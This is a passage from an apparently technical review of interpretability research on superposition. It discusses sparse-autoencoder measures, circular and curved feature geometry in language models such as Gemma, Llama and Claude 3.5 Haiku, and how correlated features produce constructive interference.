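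Attacked images activated more SAE latents than clean ones. In the network's last stage, the average number of active latents rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack with many gradient steps, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. The large increase could be due to interference, or to the attacked activations differing from the SAE's training data if it was trained only on clean images.

In December 2025, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction on a wider range of networks with a measure based on entropy. They run an SAE on many inputs and calculate each latent's share sᵢ of the total activity. The number of effective features is then

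F = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ),

and the amount of superposition is F/m. Ten equally active latents give F = 10. If one latent has 91% of the activity and the other nine have 1% each, F is only about 1.6.

To check the measure, they trained 100 toy networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions and fitted an SAE to each. The values calculated from the SAEs correlated at 0.94 with those calculated directly from the networks' weights. In another test, F levelled off as they enlarged the dictionary if the L1 penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak.

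Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference, but F can be lower or higher than that number. It can be too low when some features are rare, because by the rank argument ten independent features need ten dimensions for exact linear readout, even if nine of them are rare. In the time-of-day example F is too high, since a hundred equally active latents would give F = 100 for a circle that needs only two dimensions. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks measured in the same way, which still requires the SAE to work equally well on each.

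They applied adversarial training at several strengths to networks ranging from a single hidden layer to ResNet-18. The tasks used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and they varied the number of classes between two and ten. If robustness always requires giving up superposition, F should have fallen in every case. Instead, it depended on how demanding the task was for the size of the network:

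| Condition | Change in effective features under adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Increase, up to double |
| Ten classes | Decrease, by up to 60%, mostly in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 neurons | Decrease for every number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 neurons | Increase, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Decrease, by up to half |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Increase, up to fourfold |

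The increase in the late layers of ResNet-18 disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width. The pattern had exceptions. In networks trained on three classes, mild adversarial training often increased F, and stronger training then reduced it below its starting value. Some networks trained on two classes had fewer effective features than those trained on three, and the researchers could not explain why.

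The ImageNet result of Gorton and Lewis may be compatible with this. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a ResNet-18 may have too little capacity for ImageNet but more than enough for CIFAR-10. The two studies also used different measures, reconstruction error and entropy, which need not change together. Applying both measures to the same networks would help settle the question.

If the entropy measure is even roughly right, adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features, contrary to what the 2022 argument suggested. The toy experiments were unlikely to reveal this because their networks always had more features to represent than dimensions, so reducing interference generally meant storing fewer features. A wide two-class classifier may have unused dimensions, where it can add features without increasing overlap. Bereska and colleagues suggest that such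 networks add features that help defend against attacks.

The calculation with WᵀW supports the narrower prediction that adversarial training should reduce the overlaps an attacker can exploit, whether the number of features rises or falls. The entropy results can't confirm or refute this prediction, because F depends only on how activity is divided among the latents, not on the angles between their directions.

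## The shapes formed by features extracted from language models

If language models arranged their features as the toy networks of 2022 did, many directions in an SAE's dictionary would form small groups, such as antipodal pairs or triangles, with each group orthogonal to the others. Features in the same group would not tend to be related in meaning, because the toy features were independent and interchangeable. Overall, the directions would spread evenly over the layer's dimensions.

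Researchers have mostly reported other shapes, such as the circles and clusters already mentioned. Shi and colleagues add curves and multidimensional concepts, but list no small regular polytopes from language models. Much of this evidence comes from SAE dictionaries, and the method may have influenced the results. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that SAEs are biased towards concepts that fit their built-in assumptions.

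### Clusters of related latents

Bricken and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of their latents with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together when it flattens a high-dimensional space. Latents with related meanings lay close together, and Templeton and colleagues saw the same in Claude 3 Sonnet. Feature splitting probably explains some of this, since the latents that replace a broader one tend to point in similar directions. The latents with the most in common overlap the most in these dictionaries, whereas training pushed the toy model's feature directions apart.

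A map leaves it to the viewer to decide what counts as a cluster. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, measured the effect in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They used an SAE on layer 12 with about 16,000 latents, of which 41 were active on an average token, and tested whether latents that are active in the same passages also point in similar directions:

1. Run 50,000 documents through the model and record which latents are active in each block of 256 tokens.
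2. For every pair of latents, calculate the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables.
3. Group the latents using these correlations alone, without any information about their directions. Li and colleagues call the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain.
4. Test whether a latent's direction predicts its lobe.

When the latents were divided into three lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics, another on chat and other dialogue, and the third on scientific papers. A simple classifier predicted the lobe of unseen latents from their directions, and beat a control with random directions by 74 standard deviations. The lobes also matched clusters based only on direction, by 954 standard deviations more than chance. With 16,000 latents, even a weak relation between lobe and direction could produce figures this large, so they show that the relation is real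 but not how strong it is.

Li and colleagues also measured how evenly the directions spread over the whole space by calculating the eigenvalues of the directions' covariance matrix, which give the spread along each principal axis. The 100 largest eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their rank. At layer 12 the exponent was −0.47, so the largest eigenvalue was nearly nine times the hundredth. The exponent was −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. The spectrum of the model's own activations was much flatter, as it would be for random directions. They suggest that the middle layers compress information into fewer components, but do not explain why the structure forms.

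We can use the power law to compare these dictionaries with the toy polytopes. The directions in each toy shape are spread evenly over its few dimensions, and its eigenvalues equal its number of features per dimension. That number varies by a factor of two, from 4/3 for the tetrahedron to 8/3 for the square antiprism. No mixture of these shapes with directions of equal length would produce a factor of nine.

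### Parallelograms hidden by word length

If the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen" holds exactly, the four word vectors form a parallelogram in which two opposite sides represent the same change in meaning. Li and colleagues looked for such parallelograms among SAE latents by calculating the differences between pairs of directions and grouping similar differences, but they found mostly noise.

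They then tested the model's activations for single words, using pairs with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. The results were still poor. For example, Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern formed a shape far from a parallelogram, apparently because the largest component of the differences tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

To remove such distractions, they used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds directions along which known groups differ a lot from one another but vary little internally. After projection onto these directions, the groups were tighter and many sets of four words formed clear parallelograms, or trapezoids with one pair of parallel sides.

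Some of this improvement may come from the method. LDA takes each pair's relation as input, so it can tighten the groups even if the pairs have no common direction. A stronger test would fit the projection on some pairs and check it on others. If the parallelograms are real, they are consistent with superposition, since we would expect them if each word's activation were a sum of parts, such as a country and the property of being a capital.

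### Categories as simplices

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) found that categories form simplices, the family of polytopes that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron. They also found that hierarchically related concepts have orthogonal representations.

The argument is based on word probabilities and does not involve interference. A language model's preference for "dog" over "cat" depends on the inner product of its final activation vector with the difference between those two words' vectors. Suppose that adding a vector for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring any of them. The vector must then be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "dog" and "cat", and between those for any other two animal words.

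However, a simplex alone is weak evidence of anything. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and in thousands of dimensions a handful of points will nearly always form a simplex. Even a regular simplex is easy to produce. Subtracting the average of four orthogonal vectors of equal length from each of them gives a regular tetrahedron, with a cosine of −1/3 between any two of the resulting vectors, as in the toy model. But the toy network had fit four features into three dimensions, whereas these vectors spanned four dimensions until the subtraction removed one. A simplex of categories therefore does not show that the network saved any space.

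### How to look for the toy shapes directly

A direct search for the toy model's shapes would calculate each latent's feature dimensionality and check whether the values cluster near that model's fractions, such as 1/2 for antipodal pairs. It would also look for small groups of latents orthogonal to all the others.

The size of the dictionary complicates both checks. Dimensionalities add up to at most m, so in a dictionary with 32 latents per dimension they average at most 1/32, and at most one latent in 16 can have a dimensionality of 1/2 or more. Feature splitting lowers the values further. If ten latents point in almost the same direction, each has a dimensionality of about 1/10 or less, even if the network stores one feature with its own dimension. Antipodal pairs among latents can also be misleading, because Gao and colleagues traced some of them to a probable fault in training. A convincing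 search would merge near-duplicates first, then check whether any antipodal pairs also appear in dictionaries trained by different methods.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. Any two features can be relabelled as one two-dimensional feature, so the researchers needed a definition that rules this out. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it in either of these ways:

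- The parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The parts are never active together. The breed of a dog might be one, if the network gives each breed its own direction.

Real features rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to splitting into two parts. They compute the least mutual information between the parts over all rotations, and the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. Points spread around a circle are hard to split by both measures, because each coordinate depends on the other and no line passes near most of the points.

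An SAE has no single latent for a circle. It tends to learn many latents around the circle, because reconstructing it from just two perpendicular directions would usually require both latents to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Latents for neighbouring positions tend to have similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. They then reconstructed activations using only one group at a time and examined the principal components of the result.

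In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. The larger Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The order is surprising because nothing would put interchangeable features in calendar order. Seven items have 360 possible orders around a circle if we ignore direction and starting point, and twelve have about 20 million.

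Such clear shapes were rare. In a reply to Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), a co-author of the circle paper reported inspecting plots of 500 groups from GPT-2 small and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B. Only the days and months seemed clearly interesting in Mistral. Grouping latents by how often they were active together, instead of by direction, gave no interesting groups. The co-author warned that the method may have missed shapes that are hard to see in such plots. People may also have been most likely to notice circles because other researchers had already found them in small networks trained on modular arithmetic.

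A model could contain a circle without using it. Engels and colleagues tested this with intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using tasks that involve arithmetic with days and months, such as finding the day two days after Monday. They concluded that the models use these circles as the basic units of the computation. That conclusion may not hold for every such task. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues argue that a Llama model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, even though it also represents them on a circle.

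### A ring or seven spokes

Engels and colleagues had found that words such as "early" or "late" moved a day's representation towards the neighbouring day, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously and that positions between two days have meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day and fitted a smooth ring through the seven averages.

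Gupta and colleagues then moved an activation around the ring at constant speed at layer 2, near the start of the network. The model's output changed slowly while the activation was near a day and quickly while it was between days. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) saw a smooth response in a similar experiment, but they intervened close to the output, where few layers remained to sharpen the difference. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 28, the response was also smoother.

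They also measured how sensitive a later layer was to small changes at points on and around the ring. Sensitivity was lowest at the points for the seven days, and the low-sensitivity regions extended outwards from the centre like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that naturally occurring activations tend to lie in such regions.

If the gaps between spokes represent something, some input should produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues tried several candidates:

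| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Turned the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart |
| Uncertainty between two days | Moved activations 21–27% closer to the centre, mostly along one day's spoke |
| Context in ordinary web text | Mostly shifted all seven days together, without turning them |

Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned the representation about as much as times of day did. To check whether these small turns mattered, the researchers gave the model sentences about when a train leaves and moved the day's activation halfway towards the next day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a direction outside the plane of the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside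 this plane.

A spoke is one direction scaled by strength, which is what a feature is in the original linear picture. So the seven days look more like seven ordinary features than one continuous quantity. The definition that Engels and colleagues use doesn't distinguish between the two, because seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon are also hard to split into independent or non-overlapping parts.

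The toy network would be unlikely to arrange seven independent features in a heptagon, though the shape may look like one of the toy polytopes. Neighbours in a regular heptagon are about 51 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.62, so each active feature would strongly affect two others. The arrangement does much less harm for days of the week, since a mention of Monday is rarely also a mention of Tuesday.

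Gupta and colleagues chose a concept with only seven values, the days of the week, which makes discrete states more likely than they would be for colour or size. Part of the sensitivity pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days, although a weaker pattern remained after the researchers excluded those scores. They add that nobody fully understands why regions of low sensitivity form, so low sensitivity alone can't show that the model treats the days as separate states.

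### A curve that counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) make a better case for a continuous quantity in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published online in October 2025. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains.

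A linear probe could read this count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985. However, the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Mathematicians call a curve or surface of this kind a manifold. The curve is one-dimensional because a single number gives the position along it, although it bends through six dimensions.

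Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million covered the curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and neighbouring ranges overlapped, so two or three latents were usually active at a time. The ranges were wider at higher counts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also reports latents whose activity rises and then falls with position.

Experiments confirmed that Haiku uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. They could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing only the part of the activation in this subspace with the average for another count.

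The curve also lets the model detect the end of a line by comparing the current character count with the line's width, which it represents on a second curve. The comparison happens in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare and combine information from different tokens. Before one such head acts, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The head transforms the two curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, and its response is strongest just before the line is full. Several heads use different offsets, which lets the model estimate how many characters remain. If the counts lay along a straight line instead of a curve, no rotation could align them this way, because a linear operation could only rescale or shift them.

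### Where the ripples come from

As two counts move apart, the similarity between their vectors drops below zero, then rises above zero again, and the curve ripples as it bends. Gurnee and colleagues explain this with a circle of values, each of which should be similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others. For 150 values, this is easy in 150 dimensions but impossible in fewer, where the best approximation produces ripples.

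We can calculate the ripples for five dimensions if we make each value's neighbourhood very narrow. The similarities repeat around the circle, so the best approximation keeps a constant and the two slowest waves. Two values separated by an angle θ around the circle then have the similarity

(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ)/5.

This is 1 at θ = 0 and falls to zero at 72 degrees. It reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, returns to zero at 144, and rises to 0.2 at 180.

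The average squared similarity over all pairs is 1/5. The trace argument used for the Welch bound shows that this is the lowest average possible in five dimensions, so the rippled curve is a tight frame, like the toy polytopes. The bound sets the minimum total overlap, and the need to keep neighbours similar determines how that overlap is distributed among the pairs. Gurnee and colleagues note that the ripples are interference when the curve is described in terms of latents.

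They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. This setup resembles Thomson's problem with an added attraction between neighbours, and it produced the same ripples. On an ordinary sphere, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Modell and colleagues had found curves of this shape in representations of colours, dates and years.

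According to Gurnee and colleagues, Chris Olah predicted the ripples before Liv Gorton observed them in the neurons and latents that detect curved lines in the image classifier InceptionV1. The prediction deserves some credit, but researchers had also noticed a rippled spiral in the vectors that GPT-2 uses for token positions, so the general pattern may already have been familiar. The calculation explains why packing a curve into a few dimensions should produce ripples, but it does not give the number of dimensions Haiku uses.

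### Does this geometry lie outside superposition?

Mendel argued in 2024 that superposition leaves out something essential about activation spaces, the placement of the feature directions, which carries information that later layers can use. Suppose we built a substitute layer from a perfect description of every feature and a record of exactly when each one is active, but chose any set of nearly orthogonal directions. If superposition were a complete account, the substitute should serve the network as well as the original. Mendel thinks it would not. The calendar order of the days, the clusters on UMAP maps and feature splitting all suggest that placement follows meaning. The attention heads in Haiku later provided a concrete example, since they line up two counting curves, which they could not do if the counts were in random positions.

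One reply to the post points out that the argument depends on what the colleague is given. The inner products between all pairs of directions determine the arrangement, apart from a rotation of the space. If a description in terms of superposition is allowed to include these numbers, it leaves nothing out. Mendel had anticipated this point, but was unsure whether an enormous table of numbers counts as understanding the layer.

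The reply also states a testable version of the superposition hypothesis, in which the total interference on each feature matters but which features cause it does not. The ordered circles are strong evidence against this version. They are compatible with the weaker claim that activations are sparse sums of more directions than there are dimensions, because that claim doesn't specify where the directions should lie. They are also compatible with explanations that add statistics of the data to superposition, as Prieto and colleagues do with correlations between features.

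Mendel also considered the more radical possibility that directions are not the network's basic units. In a space where the distance between two sentences reflects how different their meanings are, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about boats and near sentences about other blue things. An SAE might find a latent for each group, even though the space was organised by distance and not built from a list of directions. A theory that replaces superposition would then explain the success of SAEs.

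Others hold that many overlapping directions can still describe a curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* answers "yes", with complications, and compares the latents on a curve to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as complementary descriptions of the character count. The latents helped them find the mechanism without knowing what to look for, while the curve made it easier to understand how the mechanism worked. They call the large number of separate latents and interactions a "complexity tax". T-Tech found that automatically generated descriptions of individual latents often missed the latents' role in counting.

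Engels and colleagues propose a position between these two. In their revised hypothesis, an activation is a sparse sum of many features that may each occupy a small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly orthogonal to one another. This still allows a layer to represent far more features than it has dimensions. The hypothesis doesn't specify the arrangement inside each subspace, so it allows the days of the week to form a circle but doesn't predict that they will.

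Some concepts can be better described by separate directions and others by a continuous curve, and the activations between latents help test which description fits. For the days of the week, Gupta and colleagues found little sign that anything meaningful lies between the seven directions. For character counts, the average activations for all 150 values lie along a smooth curve, which the ten latents reproduce closely but with slight kinks near their own directions. The continuous curve seems the more accurate description of what Haiku represents, because the kinks come from the dictionary's approximation.

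## Correlated features: why real data gives other shapes

In the toy experiments that produced regular polytopes, features were active independently of one another. Real features are rarely independent. A text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, and a photograph that shows fur probably also shows ears. When features are correlated, some combinations are common and others hardly ever occur, so a network can lower its loss by overlapping some features rather than others.

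### Features that occur together and features that exclude each other

Elhage and colleagues tried two kinds of correlation in 2022. In a correlated set, either all the features are active, with independent values, or none is. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

When there was enough room, the networks gave the features in a correlated set orthogonal directions. With less room, they placed these features side by side, and with even less, they merged them into a single direction. They tended to give mutually exclusive features opposite directions.

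We can calculate why for two equally important features that have to share one dimension. Suppose they are always active together, with probability p, and have independent values a and b between 0 and 1. If the network stores them in opposite directions, it keeps only a − b, and the expected total error is p/3. Dropping one feature gives a slightly lower error, p/3 − p²/4. Merging them and reading each as the average, (a + b)/2, gives an error of only p/12. If the two features are never active together, opposite directions cause no error.

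The merged direction is the pair's first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks such directions by variance, and keeping the top m is the best linear way to compress data to m numbers. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues stored three correlated pairs in a plane. When p was below about 0.05, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the two members of each pair adjacent. Between 0.25 and 0.5, every pair had merged, and above 0.5 the solution was close to PCA.

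When a network represented two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, the features often formed an octahedron. Each antipodal pair contained one feature from each set, so the three features within a set were orthogonal and interference occurred only when both sets were active. Larger networks showed a similar pattern, which Elhage and colleagues call a "local almost-orthogonal basis". If language models have such a basis, methods such as PCA could work on a narrow class of inputs even though the layer as a whole uses superposition.

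Correlations also make the arrangement more repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson et al., 2025) compares the angles between class directions in networks trained from different random starts. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the correlation between two networks' angles averaged 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 when the inputs had a global pattern of correlations.

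These experiments used a few artificial sets. *The Persian Rug* (2024), which solves a version of the toy model analytically, left correlated data for future work. Prieto and colleagues studied the correlations in real text.

### How interference can carry signal

Prieto and colleagues use the same ReLU network as the toy model. Before the bias and the ReLU are applied, the network's estimate of feature i is the signal, ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ, plus interference from the other features. If the features are independent, the interference contains no information about xᵢ and can only make the estimate worse. Correlated features do contain information about xᵢ, so their interference can supply part of its value, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference.

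In an extreme case, twelve features have the values xᵢ = cos(θ − 30°·i), where the angle θ changes from input to input. (A negative value means below average.) Each value is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ, so the features' covariance matrix has rank 2. If a network stores the features as directions in a plane, 30 degrees apart and each with a squared length of 1/6, a linear readout along each feature's own direction recovers every value exactly. One sixth of each reading comes from the feature itself, and the other five sixths is interference.

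Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved the general result in 1989, before the work on superposition. They showed that the best linear autoencoder projects its input onto the top m principal components. If the covariance matrix has rank at most m, this projection reconstructs the input exactly, and the interference equals the part of xᵢ missing from the signal, (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ.

The earlier limit on linear readouts, an average R² of m/n, assumed uncorrelated features, so it doesn't apply here. For correlated features with equal variance, the limit is the share of the total variance in the top m principal components. In the circle example this share is 1, while m/n is 1/6. The covariance of features in real text is only approximately low-rank, so some interference is still harmful. The ReLU and a negative bias can remove part of it.

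Weight decay favours the low-rank solution because it penalises the sum of all squared weights. For a projection onto m dimensions, this sum is the trace of WᵀW, which is m. A network that recovers features separately and filters out interference with a ReLU needs feature directions of length about 1, so its sum is roughly the number of features stored, which can be as high as n. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is 1,000 for the projection and up to about 10,000 for the ReLU solution.

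A low norm can occur without constructive interference. A network can also bring the sum down to m by storing m features and dropping the rest, much as weight decay removed rare features from the toy networks of Liu and colleagues. If the features are correlated, the network can instead keep partial information about all of them with the same sum.

### When a circle gives way to antipodal pairs

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on twelve artificial features arranged in a circle, like the months. For each sample, they picked a point on the circle and switched features on at random, with higher probabilities for features near that point. They then trained a linear network and a ReLU network at various widths.

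The linear network learned the top m principal components at every width, so its weights reflected the circle. The ReLU network matched it in very narrow layers, but from m = 6 to m = 10 it stored the features as antipodal pairs. At m = 12 each feature had its own dimension, and the weights no longer reflected the circle.

The change at m = 6 makes sense because six antipodal pairs hold exactly twelve features, the most that six dimensions can store without positive interference. The correlations also help, because features on opposite sides of the circle are rarely active together. With the paper's default settings, about 4.3 of the twelve features are active in an average sample, but two opposite features are both active in only about 0.5% of samples, compared with 13% if they were independent.

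From these settings we can calculate how much variance each solution leaves unexplained, assuming that the pairs consist of opposite features and that the network reads any dropped feature as its average:

| Dimensions | Principal components | Antipodal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 67% |
| 4 | 23% | 35% |
| 5 | 20% | 19% |
| 6 | 17% | 2% |

The first column of results leaves out any improvement from a ReLU, so the calculation can't locate the change exactly, but it does show why the circle loses its advantage at about five or six dimensions. Prieto and colleagues saw a similar change with features arranged in a figure of eight and on a sphere.

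### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues built a dataset from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They call the setup Bag-of-Words Superposition:

1. Take the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out common ones such as prepositions. Each word is one feature.
2. Take a block of 20 consecutive records, which are lines or paragraphs.
3. Set a feature to 1 if its word appears anywhere in the block and to 0 otherwise.
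4. Train the ReLU autoencoder to compress these 10,000 values to m numbers and rebuild them.

The dataset has 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples. Every block of consecutive records is a sample, so neighbouring samples share most of their text. As in the toy model, the true features are known, but their frequencies and correlations come from real writing.

With 200 dimensions, the learned word directions formed clusters on a UMAP plot, including verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them, as expected from the argument about weight norms.

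Even words that the network hardly represented, with an R² below 0.3, formed meaningful clusters, because the network had placed them along directions they share with related words. Meaningful clusters are therefore poor evidence that a network stores each feature accurately.

The months show cyclic correlations in the data. January shares a block with February or December more often than with August. PCA on the month words alone puts them around a circle in calendar order, and so does PCA on the directions that a network with 1,000 dimensions learned for them. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two of their directions were orthogonal, so they meet the definition of linear superposition. This doesn't show that the network used fewer than twelve dimensions for the months, though, since twelve overlapping directions can still span twelve dimensions.

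The word "Christmas" illustrates constructive interference. When it was the only active word, its reading was 0.2 instead of 1. Interference improved the reading in 81% of the validation samples containing "Christmas", where words such as "December" and "day" helped raise it. If "December" appears without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal. If all twelve months appear, their contributions nearly cancel.

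Words related to the Beatles are a more extreme case. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" or the members' surnames in isolation, but their R² was above 0.5 in real text. In effect, the network was partly reconstructing each word from its context.

Correlation between features complicates any count of features per dimension. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered 522 words with an R² above 0.5, and another 4,073 passed that threshold only with a nonlinear decoder. That is nearly six words per dimension, but some may pass mainly because the decoder can infer them from related words. All twelve features on the circle would pass such a test, giving six per dimension, even though the circle contains only two independent quantities.

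The same figures suggest that the older account is still needed alongside constructive interference. A linear decoder could read only the 522 most frequent words, fewer than the number of dimensions. The network needed a nonlinear readout to represent more words than it had dimensions.

How much structure remains also depends on how common the features are. As the layer widened, the months became nearly orthogonal, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept an ordered arrangement. A single layer can therefore contain some groups of features that form regular shapes and others that don't.

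### Independence was never part of the theorems

Prieto and colleagues argue that the standard picture of superposition, in which interference is noise to minimise and filter out, is incomplete for realistic data. Their results support this, but that picture comes from the toy model, which assumed independent features in its synthetic data. Compressed sensing does not require independence. If a matrix has the restricted isometry property, basis pursuit recovers every pattern of k active features, regardless of how often those features occur together.

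Correlations between features matter to a network that only has to do well on typical inputs. For features centred on their averages, Shi and colleagues give the average error of a linear readout V as the trace of (M − I)Σ(M − I)ᵀ, where M = VᵀW and Σ is the features' covariance matrix. Combinations of features that never vary in the data add nothing to this error, so the network needn't preserve them, although a uniform guarantee would have to cover them too.

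Compressed sensing needs sparse data, while constructive interference needs low-rank data. Constructive interference works for the circle of cosines even though nearly all twelve values are nonzero on every input. But it works less well on unusual inputs. The bag-of-words network recovers "Christmas" poorly when the words that usually appear with it are absent. If the code met the conditions for sparse recovery, a suitable decoder could recover "Christmas" whichever few other words were active.

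A circle in a narrow linear autoencoder could have been predicted from the month correlations and the 1989 theorem. For language models, however, Prieto and colleagues explained circles and clusters that others had already reported. Their account also implies that these shapes should fade in wider layers and persist under weight decay, but they tested this in their own small networks, not in language models.

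### How far the resemblance goes

Like language models, the bag-of-words networks arrange the months in a circle in calendar order, form clusters by topic, and show a ripple when the circle is viewed in three dimensions. When trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, they also arrange the days of the week in a circle. The networks receive no information about grammar or word order, so these shapes don't require either.

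The autoencoder reports which words appeared, while a language model predicts the next token and needs many features that aren't words. Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions and found similar circles and clusters. But its task was to identify all the vocabulary words seen so far, which also rewards storing a bag of words.

The autoencoder and language models also differ in what counts as occurring together. In the autoencoder, the circle arises because several months appear in the same 20 records. In language models, researchers usually find circles by comparing activations at the token for each day or month, and a single token can't be both "Monday" and "Tuesday". Correlations across a passage could still shape these activations if the layer also carries information about the surrounding words, or if related words lead to similar predictions, but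 the bag-of-words experiments don't establish either condition.

Block length also matters. Prieto and colleagues found that longer blocks had a lower effective rank, and that a linear decoder could then account for more of the network's output. The strength of constructive interference therefore depends on the block length the researchers chose, and nobody knows which length best matches what a language model stores in one activation vector.

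Li and colleagues found more direct evidence in Gemma-2-2b, where latents that are active in the same passages tend to point in similar directions, though feature splitting could produce part of this link.

### Presence-coding and value-coding

Some circles appear even though the data contain no relevant correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained one small network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the sum returns to 0 after 112. They trained a second to classify the direction from one American city to another as one of eight. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities occurred together more often than others. The first network still arranged its numbers in circles, and the second learned something close to a map of the cities.

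They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, and a linear readout can recover the number. Doubling the "cat" feature might mean stronger evidence of a cat, but doubling a cosine gives either the cosine of a different angle or a value that isn't the cosine of any angle.

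In the city network, a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to with an R² of 0.98. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions for the coordinates in the learned vectors, less than a tenth of the dimensions, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed just those directions, it fell to 22%. In the addition network, accuracy was 94% with only the corresponding directions and 3% without them. Both networks therefore relied on the values, and their shapes arose from the task.

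The definitions of the two kinds overlap more than the examples suggest. Suppose a linear readout recovers the presence xᵢ of each month. The sum of these readings with weights cos(30°·i) is also a linear readout. When one month is present, this sum gives the cosine of that month's position in the year, so the months satisfy both definitions. To choose the better description, we have to know where the arrangement came from or how later layers use it.

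Work on language models has begun to examine whether the models use these shapes. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, uses base-10 addition to answer questions about months. Asked which month is six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches, and never answered with a month. They could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the layer where the sum forms.

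So this calculation doesn't appear to need Llama's circle for the months, as one would expect if the circle came from the statistics of text. Gupta and colleagues found seven separate states for the days of the week, which also suggests presence-coding, and they note that correlations in the training data could produce such a circle. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit value-coding better, because the model uses positions along the curve to predict line breaks.

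### Rival explanations of the circle of months

If the circle comes from text, the reason may be a symmetry in how words co-occur rather than constructive interference. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle from this symmetry in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, not on which months they are. A table of co-occurrences with this property has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. Training word vectors amounts to learning the table's leading eigenvectors, and the pair of waves with the lowest frequency places the months on a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those that relate musical chords.

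Karkada and colleagues then took a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words and deleted every co-occurrence between two months. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months (except "May", which they left out) in the right order around a circle. Many other words, such as "ski", are seasonal, and the months' co-occurrences with a handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to reconstruct the order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

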